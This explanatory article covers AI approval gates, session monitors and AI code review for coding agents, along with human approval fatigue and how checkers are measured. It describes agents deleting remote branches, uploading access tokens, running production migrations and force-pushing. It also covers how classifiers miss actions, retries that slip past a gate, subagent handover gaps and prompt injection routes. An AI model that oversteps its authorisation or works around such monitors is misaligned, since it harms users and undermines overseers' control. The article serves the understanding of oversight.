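# AI checking AI: using language models to review the code and actions of AI agents

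## Why AI models are used to check AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that uses software tools to carry out a task, whereas an ordinary chatbot only writes text. Each step the agent takes with these tools, such as running a command, editing a file or calling a web service, is an action. Software development has adopted agents more than any other field, and agents there now write more code and take more actions than the people responsible for them can read. Developers therefore use other AI models to do part of the checking. Some approve or block actions before they run, some read the record of the work afterwards, and some review the finished code, alongside automated tests and human reviewers. The word "checker" covers all of these models, tests and people.

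### What a coding agent does

A developer gives a coding agent a request in ordinary language. The model reads some files and proposes an action. The software around the model carries out the action and returns the result as text, which the model uses to choose its next action. This loop repeats until the task is finished or the agent gives up. A session is the ordered record of everything the agent saw, reasoned and did on the task. Papers also call it a trajectory or transcript.

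Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, distinguish agents whose work a developer watches and approves as it happens from agents that do a whole task on their own and then open a pull request. A pull request is a proposed change to a codebase, submitted for review before it is merged into the shared version. The distinction is blurring because the same product can often work either way.

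Things can go wrong if, for example, a developer at an online shop tells an agent that the order history page takes eight seconds to load and asks it to speed up the database query behind the page.

1. The agent finds the query and times it. The database turns out to read through every order the shop has ever taken.
2. It rewrites the query. The new version matches orders to shipments and, as a side effect, leaves out any order that has not shipped yet.
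3. It writes a test in which a customer with three shipped orders opens the page and gets three orders back. The test passes.
4. It writes a migration, a script that changes the structure of a database, to add an index that spares the database the full read. Then it runs the script. The script takes the database's address from a settings file, and the address belongs to the live shop, not to the test copy. While the index builds, the shop cannot record new orders.
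5. It opens a pull request containing the new query, the test and the migration script.

The agent made two mistakes, a bug in the query and a command run on the wrong database, and they show up in different places.

### Where a checker can look

An approval gate allows or blocks a single action before it runs, so it could intervene at step 4. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes such a gate for the company's coding agent. A model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This gate would see the migration command and the user's request, which never mentioned a migration, and that might be enough for it to block the command. It would not see the contents of the settings file. It would also miss the faulty query, because edits to files inside the project skip the gate. The reasoning for this exemption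 is that people can review those edits later through version control.

A session monitor is a model that reads the agent's session during or after its work and raises alerts. If the agent opened the settings file, the monitor can also see the address of the live database. A monitor that reads the session an hour later can still explain why the shop lost some orders.

The new code passes the project's test suite because nobody wrote a test for an unshipped order. An AI code reviewer, a model that reads a proposed change and comments on faults before the merge, has a better chance of catching the fault in the query. But according to Trębacz in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk on the reviewer that OpenAI runs on its own code, even a model with access to the whole repository lacks the developer's specific intentions and, often, the full environment in which the code runs.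 The reviewer would have to guess whether the shop wants unshipped orders on the page. Nothing in the changed files would show that the migration had already run on the live database.

A person can step in at any of these points and may know what the shop wants. But people have little time, and they become less attentive when they approve one command after another.

| Checker | What it sees | When it acts | Can it stop the work? | What it cannot see |
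|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | One proposed action, with as much of the session as its designers pass on | Before the action runs | Yes, by blocking the action | Actions that its rules exempt; parts of the session that its designers leave out |
| Session monitor | The request, the agent's reasoning, its actions and their results | During the work or after it | Usually not alone; it alerts a person, sometimes too late | Effects outside the session; wishes the developer never wrote down |
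| Test suite | How the code behaves in the cases someone thought to write | When a developer or agent runs it, usually before a merge | Yes, if the team merges only code that passes | Cases without a test; commands the agent ran along the way |
| AI code reviewer | The changed lines, often with the rest of the repository | When the author opens a pull request | Only if the team makes its approval a condition of merging | The developer's intentions; the live system; earlier commands |
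| Person | Whatever they take the time to open | At any point | Yes | Whatever they have no time to read |

A sandbox is a restricted environment that limits which files, networks and systems an agent can reach, but it doesn't evaluate the agent's actions. In the invented task, it would have kept the agent from reaching the live database. Anthropic says sandboxing is safe but takes a lot of work to maintain, because each new capability needs its own configuration and any task that requires network access breaks the isolation.

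### Why an agent does damage

Anthropic gives four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action.

The first is overeagerness. The agent understands the goal and works towards it, but goes further than the user would allow, for instance by using a password it happened to find or deleting something in its way. Anthropic considers this hard to catch because the agent's reasoning reads like ordinary problem-solving. The company's internal log of such incidents includes an agent that misread an instruction and deleted branches (parallel copies of the code) on a remote server, one that uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and one that attempted migrations against a production database (one that real customers use).

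An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges what its action will affect. In step 4 of the invented task, for example, the agent treats a shared resource as a private test copy.

In a prompt injection, an outsider plants instructions in a file, web page or tool result, and the agent follows them instead of the user's. An agent looking up advice on database tuning, for example, might find such instructions on a web page it opens.

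Finally, a misaligned model pursues a goal of its own. When Anthropic introduced its gate, it wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it tests for it in every model it releases.

An approval gate has the same remedy for each of these causes, which is to block the action. Blocking does nothing against a fifth, more ordinary cause, which is a bug. The rewritten query in step 2 involves no dangerous command, and the agent's edits do no harm until they are merged and customers can no longer find their orders. One developer interviewed for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) described a similar case. An AI-written fix solved the reported problem but broke the way almost everyone views their mail, and the team noticed only once the change was in the codebase.

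### How to measure a checker

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions in a day and a checker examines 800 of them. Coverage, the share of actions or changes that a checker examines, is then 80%. Suppose also that 20 of the 800 are harmful, and that the checker sorts them as follows.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless actions | 39 | 741 | 780 |

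Recall is the share of real problems in the examined items that the checker catches, here 15 of 20, or 75%. The miss rate, which many papers call the false-negative rate, is the share it misses, here 25%. The false alarm rate, or false-positive rate, is the share of harmless items that the checker flags, here 39 of 780, or 5%. Precision is the share of flags that point to a real problem, here 15 of 54, or about 28%.

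Recall and precision are easy to misread. Recall counts only the actions the checker examined. If the 200 unexamined actions contained another 5 harmful ones, the checker caught 15 of 25 overall, or 60%, which is lower than its recall. Precision depends heavily on how rare the problems are. If only 2 of the 800 examined actions were harmful, a checker with the same recall and false alarm rate would raise about 40 false alarms for every one or two real catches, and its precision would drop below 4%. Because most agent actions are harmless, most of a checker's alarms can be false even when its false alarm rate is low.

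Developers can trade missed bugs for false alarms, or the reverse, by changing the reviewer's instructions. In Trębacz's example, GPT-5 reviews code with high recall and low precision when told to report every issue it can find, and the reverse when told to report only serious bugs that a developer would surely fix.

### The pressure on human review

The first reason to use models as checkers is the volume of code that agents help produce. Demirer and colleagues tracked more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Agents working beside the developer increased lines of code by 741%, pull requests by 65%, and releases of finished software by only 20%.

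Their explanation is a model in which every stage of production combines the work arriving from the stage before with human effort at that stage, including review. If the arriving work grows by a factor $A$ and human effort stays fixed, the stage's output grows by a factor of

$$[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

where $\theta$ measures how strongly the stage depends on the arriving work, and $\sigma$ measures how easily that work can stand in for human effort. They estimate $\sigma$ at 0.25, which makes $\rho$ equal to −3. With $\theta$ set at one half for illustration, twice as much code raises the next stage's output by 21%, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by 26%. More code soon stops helping unless somebody, or something, reviews faster.

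This evidence for a human bottleneck is indirect, since the estimate is based on how the gains shrink between stages. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses data on the reviews themselves, from 718 firms. After a firm adopted agents, pull requests rose by 23%, reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. The paper's November update covers 655 firms and finds that pull requests rose by 35.7% and the time from submission to approval by 56.1%, according to *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026). The update also suggests that review has not collapsed as a safeguard. Firms moved labour from coding to review, and bug reports per developer did not change significantly, although the data don't include outages. Someone already familiar with the code did 82.8% of the reviews, and Woodruff infers that a company cannot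 increase its review capacity simply by hiring.

Many teams have turned to AI review under this load. In *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that…*, Kerner (2026) reports the results of a survey by the software publication LeadDev of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Of the respondents, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review the code those agents wrote, 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and 67% said pull requests had grown. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so the results may overstate the bottleneck.

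In these organisations, AI review mostly supplements human review, and 82% of respondents said that developers still review most or all AI-generated code by hand. However, 58% said they understand the intent of such code but not every detail, and another 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. Only 22% said that their organisations track the defects that reach production, so most have little way of knowing whether either kind of review works.

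Models can review more code than people can. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in a written companion to the OpenAI talk, argue that the volume of code soon exceeds what people can oversee thoroughly, and according to Trębacz a model now reviews every pull request in OpenAI's internal repositories. Some teams go further and stop writing code by hand. At a conference covered in InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), Brian Yang of OpenAI described how agents built the company's advertising product with no human-written code, using layers of tests, sandboxes and batched pull request reviews as safeguards. Organizations disagree sharply about whether people should still review code. Newman and colleagues cite the software company StrongDM, whose instructions to its agents forbid human review. They also cite guidelines from the security foundation OWASP and the Debian operating system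 project that require human review of every pull request.

One objection is that a model may share the blind spots of the agent it checks. Trębacz acknowledges that OpenAI's code writer and code reviewer are parts of the same model. A reviewer's errors are correlated with the author's when the two miss the same problems more often than they would by chance. Such a reviewer catches a smaller share of the author's bugs than its recall on other people's bugs would suggest.

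AI review has also not yet relieved the people it was meant to help, at least where researchers have looked. Newman and colleagues, three of whom work at Microsoft, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in the summer of 2026. Of those who answered the question, 56% said keeping up with reviews had become harder since AI-written code arrived, and 22% said it had become easier. Nearly all respondents (93%) had seen an AI review bot comment on pull requests they review, and 82% had used AI for review themselves. Most of those who rated its effects said it made their reviews better and faster. Yet respondents who used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who did not, probably because developers with the longest queues are more likely to use it.

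## What human reviewers catch

### Reading a random sample

A team that cannot read everything its agents do can still pick a random share of the work and read that share carefully. Let $s$ be the team's coverage, $h$ its recall, and $k$ the number of problems in all the work. Each problem reaches a reader with probability $s$, and the reader spots it with probability $h$, so it escapes with probability $1 - sh$. If the problems are scattered independently, the chance of catching at least one is

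$$1 - (1 - sh)^k$$

If human reviewers read a 5% sample of the work and spot 90% of the problems in that sample, they have a 4.5% chance of catching any given problem. With ten problems, the chance of catching at least one is $1 - 0.955^{10}$, or about 37%, and it takes 16 problems for that chance to exceed 50%. Better reviewers would hardly help, since even a perfect reviewer would have only a 5% chance of catching any given problem.

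A model that reads everything has $s = 1$, and its recall takes the place of $h$. It would need a recall of only 4.5% to match the human sample.

| Who reads | Coverage | Recall | Chance of catching a lone problem | Chance of catching at least one of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, reading a random sample | 5% | 90% | 4.5% | 37% |
| A weak model, reading everything | 100% | 20% | 20% | 89% |
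| A middling model, reading everything | 100% | 50% | 50% | 99.9% |

The last column overstates the models' performance because the formula assumes that the chance of catching each problem is independent of the others. That is roughly right for a random human sample if the problems are in different changes. (If all ten are in one pull request, the chance that a reviewer opens it is only 5%.) But a model tends to miss the same kinds of problem each time. If its recall is 50% because it catches every faulty database query and no missing permission checks, it will miss all ten problems when all ten are missing permission checks.

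Catching at least one problem is also a modest goal when each problem does separate damage. Of ten problems, the human sample catches 0.45 on average and the middling model catches five. Finding one problem is much more useful if it prompts people to look for the rest.

A random sample is better than a model's flags for estimating how often problems occur. Suppose agents make 10,000 changes, and people read 500 of them at random and find nine bad ones. That is 1.8% of the sample, or 2% after dividing by $h$ to allow for the problems they missed, which suggests about 200 bad changes in all. Because the sample is small, the true number could easily be anywhere from 100 to 380. But the estimate isn't biased towards the kinds of problem a model recognises, as a count of its flags would be. That count would also include false alarms.

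The estimate depends on $h$, and the 90% above is an assumption. Anthropic found that people caught roughly one problem in seven when they had to approve an agent's actions one by one. If readers catch problems at that rate, the same nine finds imply nearly 1,300 bad changes.

### Approving every action

Asking a person to approve each action means, in theory, that every action gets reviewed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test of how well people do this. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and told them only that it was a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only the text changed, so approving it did no harm.

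The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The classifier, the model behind Anthropic's approval gate, blocked 937 of the 1,053, or 89%, and missed six of the 143 that the testers blocked. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Setting $s = 1$ and $h = 0.136$ in the formula gives a 13.6% chance of stopping a single dangerous command. Careful readers who catch 90% of the dangerous commands they read would have the same chance of catching it if they read about 15% of the actions, but they might read it too late to prevent the damage.

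Anthropic calls this loss of attention approval fatigue, and cites as further evidence that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts. A high approval rate doesn't by itself show inattention, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's automated reviewer, which makes the same kind of decision in the user's place, approves around 99% of requests, a higher rate than that of Claude Code's users.

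Users' responses to plans are more informative. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval. Rejecting a plan may only mean that the user wants the task done another way, so the two rates don't measure quite the same thing. But the plan rejections do suggest that people engage when they can compare a proposal with what they wanted.

Many users have also removed the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python command can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own staff allowed every command beginning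 with "python". In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI, 720 would have interrupted a person under manual approval, which partly explains why people write these rules. Users who write them can miss a harmful action because they are never asked about it, as well as because they approve it without paying attention.

Users appear to approve more actions automatically as they gain experience. Resilient Cyber's *the human in the loop illusion* reports that in an earlier Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had switched from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in.

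### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers were working in codebases that weren't theirs, so they had nothing of their own to lose and lacked the local knowledge that might alarm a developer who sees the name of a live server. Both factors probably lowered their score. Knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful, or it could have convinced them that nothing in the test environment mattered.

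Part of the decline over a session may reflect which testers remained rather than fatigue, because those who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach 50 of them.

Anthropic was also studying its own product, and it published no false alarm rates for this experiment. Without them, it is unclear how much of the classifier's lead came from telling dangerous commands from safe ones and how much from blocking more commands overall. Clearly dangerous commands should also be the easiest for a classifier to catch. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that used deliberately ambiguous cases, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported for ordinary traffic.

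These are stronger reasons to doubt the exact figures than to doubt the ranking, because the gap is 75 percentage points and sampling error on the human figure is only about two points either way. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post on the announcement, Willison (2026) accepts that constant confirmation makes people careless, but points out that the classifier still let 11% through and asks for independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

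Anthropic also has some evidence from real projects. Among sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. This comparison is harder to interpret than the experiment because the sessions were not a random sample, the users had chosen their own mode, and a model graded the harm.

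People did far better in the closest independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve or reject each action blocked 59.6% of these overreaching actions and allowed 94.1% of the actions the task required.

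Part of the difference must come from the tasks. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, and the session ended after 18 prompts. Some of the overreach was also mild enough that participants might have welcomed it. Of the 34 participants, 30 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

In a second group, a model handled the routine actions and referred the doubtful ones to the participant. It referred all seven cases of overreach, but participants still approved them 46% of the time. A third group, which wrote standing rules in advance, did worst. Participants could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each category of action, and they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the agent then asked, they approved two thirds of the overreach.

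### Why people approve what they should block

Dangerous actions were common in Yan's experiment, at seven in 18, and very rare in Anthropic's. Psychologists have known for two decades about the low-prevalence effect, which is that people miss rare targets more often than common ones. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the original experiment, in which searchers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

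Training does not seem to remove the low-prevalence effect. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) reviews research in which radiologists and airport screeners show much the same pattern as novices. People miss rare targets because they demand more evidence before reporting one, not because their eyesight gets worse. Feedback can strengthen the effect, because a long run of confirmed "nothing here" answers teaches people to expect nothing. In some tasks, the effect appeared only when people received feedback. By analogy, a developer gets a similar lesson each time a command runs without harm, though these experiments used images, not commands.

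Approval prompts are often a poor basis for a decision. Most of them in commercial products show the raw command on a single line, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) ranks among the least informative designs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the action may not contain the information a person needs. This is why the migration command at the online shop in the opening example would have looked ordinary to a developer.

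*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) collected 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these cases the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt did not convey what the command would do (some reports involved both).

Developers describe their own behaviour in similar terms. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more, 107 of whom answered the questions about permission requests. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges.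 If they do, reviewers' recall may be a good deal higher on obvious deletions than on commands that look routine. The survey can't confirm that they do, since people tend to overstate their diligence.

Adding more approval prompts therefore doesn't always make a system safer. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) simulates reviewers whose attention drops with each request, and finds that referring more actions to them can make a system less safe. The best number of referrals depends on how fast real people tire.

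People are no better at noticing when the agent itself is compromised. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which only 8.6% of 303 participants noticed anything wrong while working with a compromised agent. Technical experts sometimes did worse than others.

### Reviewing finished code

A reviewer of a pull request has more time and context than someone who approves a command, but may not use them. In a survey in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), only 25% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it, while 73.3% said they ran the code and checked the output. Nearly all respondents (99.1%) had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug.

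There is some evidence that reviewers relax with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 11,429 reviews of agents' pull requests on GitHub by 400 repeat reviewers between January and July 2025. The approval rate rose from 27.9% in the earliest tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the latest tenth. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient overall.

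The agents may instead have improved, in which case it would be sensible for reviewers to approve more and comment less. The study has no measure of code quality, so it can't rule this out. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up, slightly weakens the case that reviewers became careless. It confirms the gradual rise in approvals, but finds that the comments people did write stayed as detailed, technical and useful by its measures as before.

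Other data point towards more human oversight. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found that over 50% of the agent pull requests merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 the share had dropped to about 14%, which is also the usual figure for human-written changes. The two findings can both be true, because a team can review a larger share of its pull requests while reading each one less closely.

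The kind of review also matters. In the same data, the developer who had assigned the agent the work was the only person to review 40.1% of agent pull requests. The comparable figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, agents' changes get more independent review than human ones; otherwise, they get less. A different analysis, *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), covered agent pull requests that had received some review. AI agents alone had reviewed 57.6% of them, and people alone had reviewed 8.1%. A quarter of the human comments were instructions to an agent, which is closer to managing the work than to checking it.

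People do not necessarily check code less carefully because AI wrote it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, sometimes labelled "AI-generated". The label made them look at the code for longer, by up to 60% when it was more complex, but their eye movements suggested that they read it no more thoroughly. The researchers planted faults in the code but did not score how many the participants found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

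*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone and Camporese, 2026) found signs of a bias against AI authorship. In the study, 111 students and 14 professionals chose between pairs of security fixes. Participants tended to switch their choice when told that a person had written the other fix, although models had written both. Such a bias could make reviewers more suspicious of an agent's code without making their suspicions more accurate.

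Reviewers increasingly start from an AI's comments, and this changes where they look. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports an experiment with 29 developers, some of whom received a review by ChatGPT before writing their own. They kept 89% of the issues it had raised and concentrated on the lines it had pointed to. They found more minor faults than developers who worked without it, but no greater number of serious ones. They also saved no time, as *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) notes. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and a current one would direct people to more of the serious faults. But a person who looks mainly at the lines a model flags is still likely to overlook faults elsewhere in the code.

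## Checking an action before it runs

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published details of how their approval gates work. Anthropic's gate is the auto mode of Claude Code, and OpenAI's is Auto-review, a mode of its coding agent Codex. In both, a model answers the permission prompts that would otherwise go to a person. The gates differ in which actions are sent to the model and how much of the session it reads.

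Both gates are recent. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced auto mode as a research preview for Team plan customers, and in August 2026 the company made it the default for most paying individuals and teams. According to Anthropic's product documentation, *Permission modes*, as of November 2026 interactive terminal sessions start in auto mode by default on every plan. OpenAI released Auto-review in April 2026. Trębacz and colleagues report that by the end of that month it accounted for most of the company's own use of the Codex desktop app.

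### How auto mode decides

When the agent proposes an action, Claude Code takes it through a fixed order and stops at the first step that settles the matter.

1. Claude Code applies any rules that the user or company has written to allow, refuse or ask about particular actions. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these, such as a rule that allows every Python command, because otherwise the classifier would never see the commands most capable of doing damage. A narrow rule, such as one that allows a single test command, stays in force.
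2. It lets through actions that only read, such as opening or searching a file, and most edits to files inside the project.
3. It sends almost everything else to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the launch of further agents. The classifier first gives a one-word verdict, without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the verdict is to allow, the action runs.
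4. If the verdict is to block, the same model reads the same input again and reasons step by step before it gives a final answer.

Despite the exemption in step 2, edits to a list of protected files go to the classifier even when the files are inside the project. The list covers the repository's internal records, scripts that run when a terminal opens, and the agent's settings. If Claude Code recognises a command that would delete the user's home folder or the whole disk, it asks the user in the terminal instead of sending the command to the classifier. It refuses the command if the user doesn't answer within two minutes.

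The classifier works from a long written instruction. Part of it is the same for every customer and explains how to interpret commands and consent. Companies can edit the rest, which lists the systems they trust, the kinds of action to block and the exceptions. By default, the only trusted systems are the project folder and the remote copies of the repository already linked to it. The default rules block many actions, including mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to a production database, and merging a pull request that no person has approved.

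The fixed part tells the classifier to judge what a command would do, whatever its wording. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier has to judge the script. It must also treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In Anthropic's example, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent looked through the jobs on a shared cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The classifier should block this because the job might belong to someone else.

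The migration at the online shop falls under the default rule on production databases, but the classifier would have trouble applying that rule without the address in the settings file.

### What the classifier reads

The classifier reads the user's messages, the agent's commands and the project's file of standing instructions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations because an agent could use them to talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved the step. It also removes the results of the agent's tools because a prompt injection would arrive through them. If a file tells the agent to upload the project's passwords to some web address, the classifier never sees the file, but it does see a command to upload passwords that the user didn't ask for, which should be enough for it to block the command.

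Anthropic also tested other combinations of inputs to the classifier. Adding the agent's explanations and tool results made the classifier do worse on a test set of overeager actions, possibly because a longer record is harder to read and contains more of the agent's own framing. When the classifier saw only the commands, without the user's messages, it missed the fewest actions it should have blocked, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly requested.

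Anthropic acknowledges that this design has a drawback. If the agent cancels a job by its number and the user never mentioned that number, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

Anthropic has since restored some of the missing information. Before a command that would discard unsaved changes to the code runs, Claude Code itself checks whether there are any and tells the classifier. It also checks whether the code repository receiving an upload is public or private. Anthropic made some of these changes after Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the gate with synthetic attacks.

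*Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes Caper, a research gate that runs a command in an environment that can undo it before deciding whether to block it. Caper judges the recorded effects, and the environment rolls the command back if Caper blocks it. A gate of this kind doesn't have to predict what a command will do, but it suits changes to local files better than emails or writes to another company's server, which nobody can roll back.

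A separate model scans the tool results that the classifier doesn't see, including web pages, files and command output, before the agent reads them. If something looks like a prompt injection, the model adds a warning to the text, but the agent still reads it. An attacker therefore has to get past the screening and persuade the agent to issue a command that the classifier accepts as something the user wanted.

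### Handovers and repeated denials

Agents often pass part of a task to another agent, called a subagent. This is a problem for a gate that relies on the user's messages, because the subagent's instructions come from the first agent. To a classifier that monitors only the subagent, those instructions look like a user's request, so everything in them appears authorised.

The classifier therefore checks the instructions before the subagent starts, while it can still compare them with what the user said. It then checks the subagent's actions in the usual order. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews the full list of its actions and its final report, since an injection may have taken over the subagent partway through. The check at the start can stop the subagent from running, but the check at the end can only attach a warning to the report, which the first agent still receives.

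After a denial, the session continues, and the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way without working around the block. After three denials in a row, or 20 in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Some limit like this is necessary because an agent can try more than once. Anthropic estimates the classifier's miss rate at 17%. If attempts at something harmful were independent, at least one would get through 43% of the time in three attempts and 98% of the time in 20. These figures are too high because the classifier tends to treat similar commands alike, but they still show why 20 attempts is a generous allowance.

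The limit has become weaker for agents that run unattended. When Anthropic first described auto mode, Claude Code ended a session that reached the limit if there was no user to ask. According to the November documentation, it now lets the agent keep working, though it still refuses the blocked action.

### The arithmetic of two stages

The classifier blocks an action only if both of its stages say so. Let $r_1$ and $f_1$ be the recall and false alarm rate of the fast filter, and let $r_2$ and $f_2$ be the shares of its correct and incorrect flags that the slower check upholds. For the two stages together,

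$$r = r_1 r_2, \qquad f = f_1 f_2$$

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions. The fast filter alone flagged 8.5% of them, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Anthropic measured misses on 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. The fast filter alone missed 6.6% of these and the two stages together missed 17%, though such a small sample gives only a rough estimate.

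Since $r_1$ is 93.4% and $r$ is 83%, $r_2$ is about 89%, which is the share of the filter's correct flags that the slower check upholds. The same calculation gives an $f_2$ of about 5%, so the slower check rejects about 95% of the filter's false alarms.

Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how rare harmful actions are. Suppose ten of every 10,000 actions reaching the classifier are harmful.

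| | Harmful actions blocked | Harmless actions blocked | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 9.3 | 849 | 1% |
| Both stages | 8.3 | 40 | 17% |

Under this assumption, the slower check lets through one more harmful action and prevents about 810 harmless ones from being blocked. It runs on only about 860 of the 10,000 actions, which limits the compute used for reasoning.

The fast filter alone would wrongly block eight or nine of every hundred actions it checked. An agent would reach the limit of 20 denials in most long sessions, and many users would presumably turn the gate off. With both stages, a session of a hundred checked actions has about a one in three chance of at least one wrong block, if wrong blocks are independent of each other. One customer, the payroll company Gusto, told Anthropic that about 10% of its sessions include a denial, right or wrong.

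The slower second stage can't catch harmful actions that the filter misses, because it only reviews actions the filter has flagged. On these 52 actions, even perfect reasoning in the second stage would leave the miss rate at 6.6%. The extra ten percentage points come from actions that the filter flagged and the second stage then allowed after reasoning about them.

### Misreading consent

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as authorised by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request), and the agent might force-push, which overwrites the branch's shared history and can destroy other people's work. The classifier detects the force push but allows it because the user's request seems related. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier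 treated that approval as covering the new action too.

This is hard to fix because people rarely spell out what they permit. Someone who asks an agent to tidy a pull request wants it to make changes without asking about each one. A classifier that required explicit permission for every step would bring back the false alarms that the second stage removes. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but every version it tried did more harm than good.

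The rules have nevertheless become stricter. As of November 2026, a user who wants to clear a block has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "You can force-push" is not enough without the name of the branch. The permission covers one action unless the user says it also applies to later ones. Some actions, such as sending secrets outside the company, stay blocked even if the user permits them. These rules address the kind of miss that Anthropic described, but its August figures come from different tests, so it is unclear how far the 17% has fallen.

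The classifier also enforces bans that the user states in the conversation. If the user says "don't push", it blocks pushes until the user lifts the ban, even if the agent decides the reason for the ban has passed. But the classifier finds the ban by rereading the conversation each time it checks an action. In a long session, Claude Code condenses earlier messages to save space, which can remove the ban. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anything that must be guaranteed.

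Anthropic called the 17% a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission checks, but arguably a step backwards for people who carefully review every action. The second group may be small, since Anthropic's paid testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

### Auto-review and the sandbox

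OpenAI's Auto-review checks only the actions that Codex's sandbox forbids. By default, Codex can read files, edit files in certain folders and run commands on the local machine without approval, but it has no network access. When the agent wants to do something the sandbox forbids, such as connect to a server or edit a file elsewhere on the computer, Auto-review sends the request to a second Codex agent whose only task is to approve or deny it.

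OpenAI separates the reviewer from the main agent because the main agent is trained to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat the boundary on its actions as another obstacle. A separate reviewer is also easier to test and improve.

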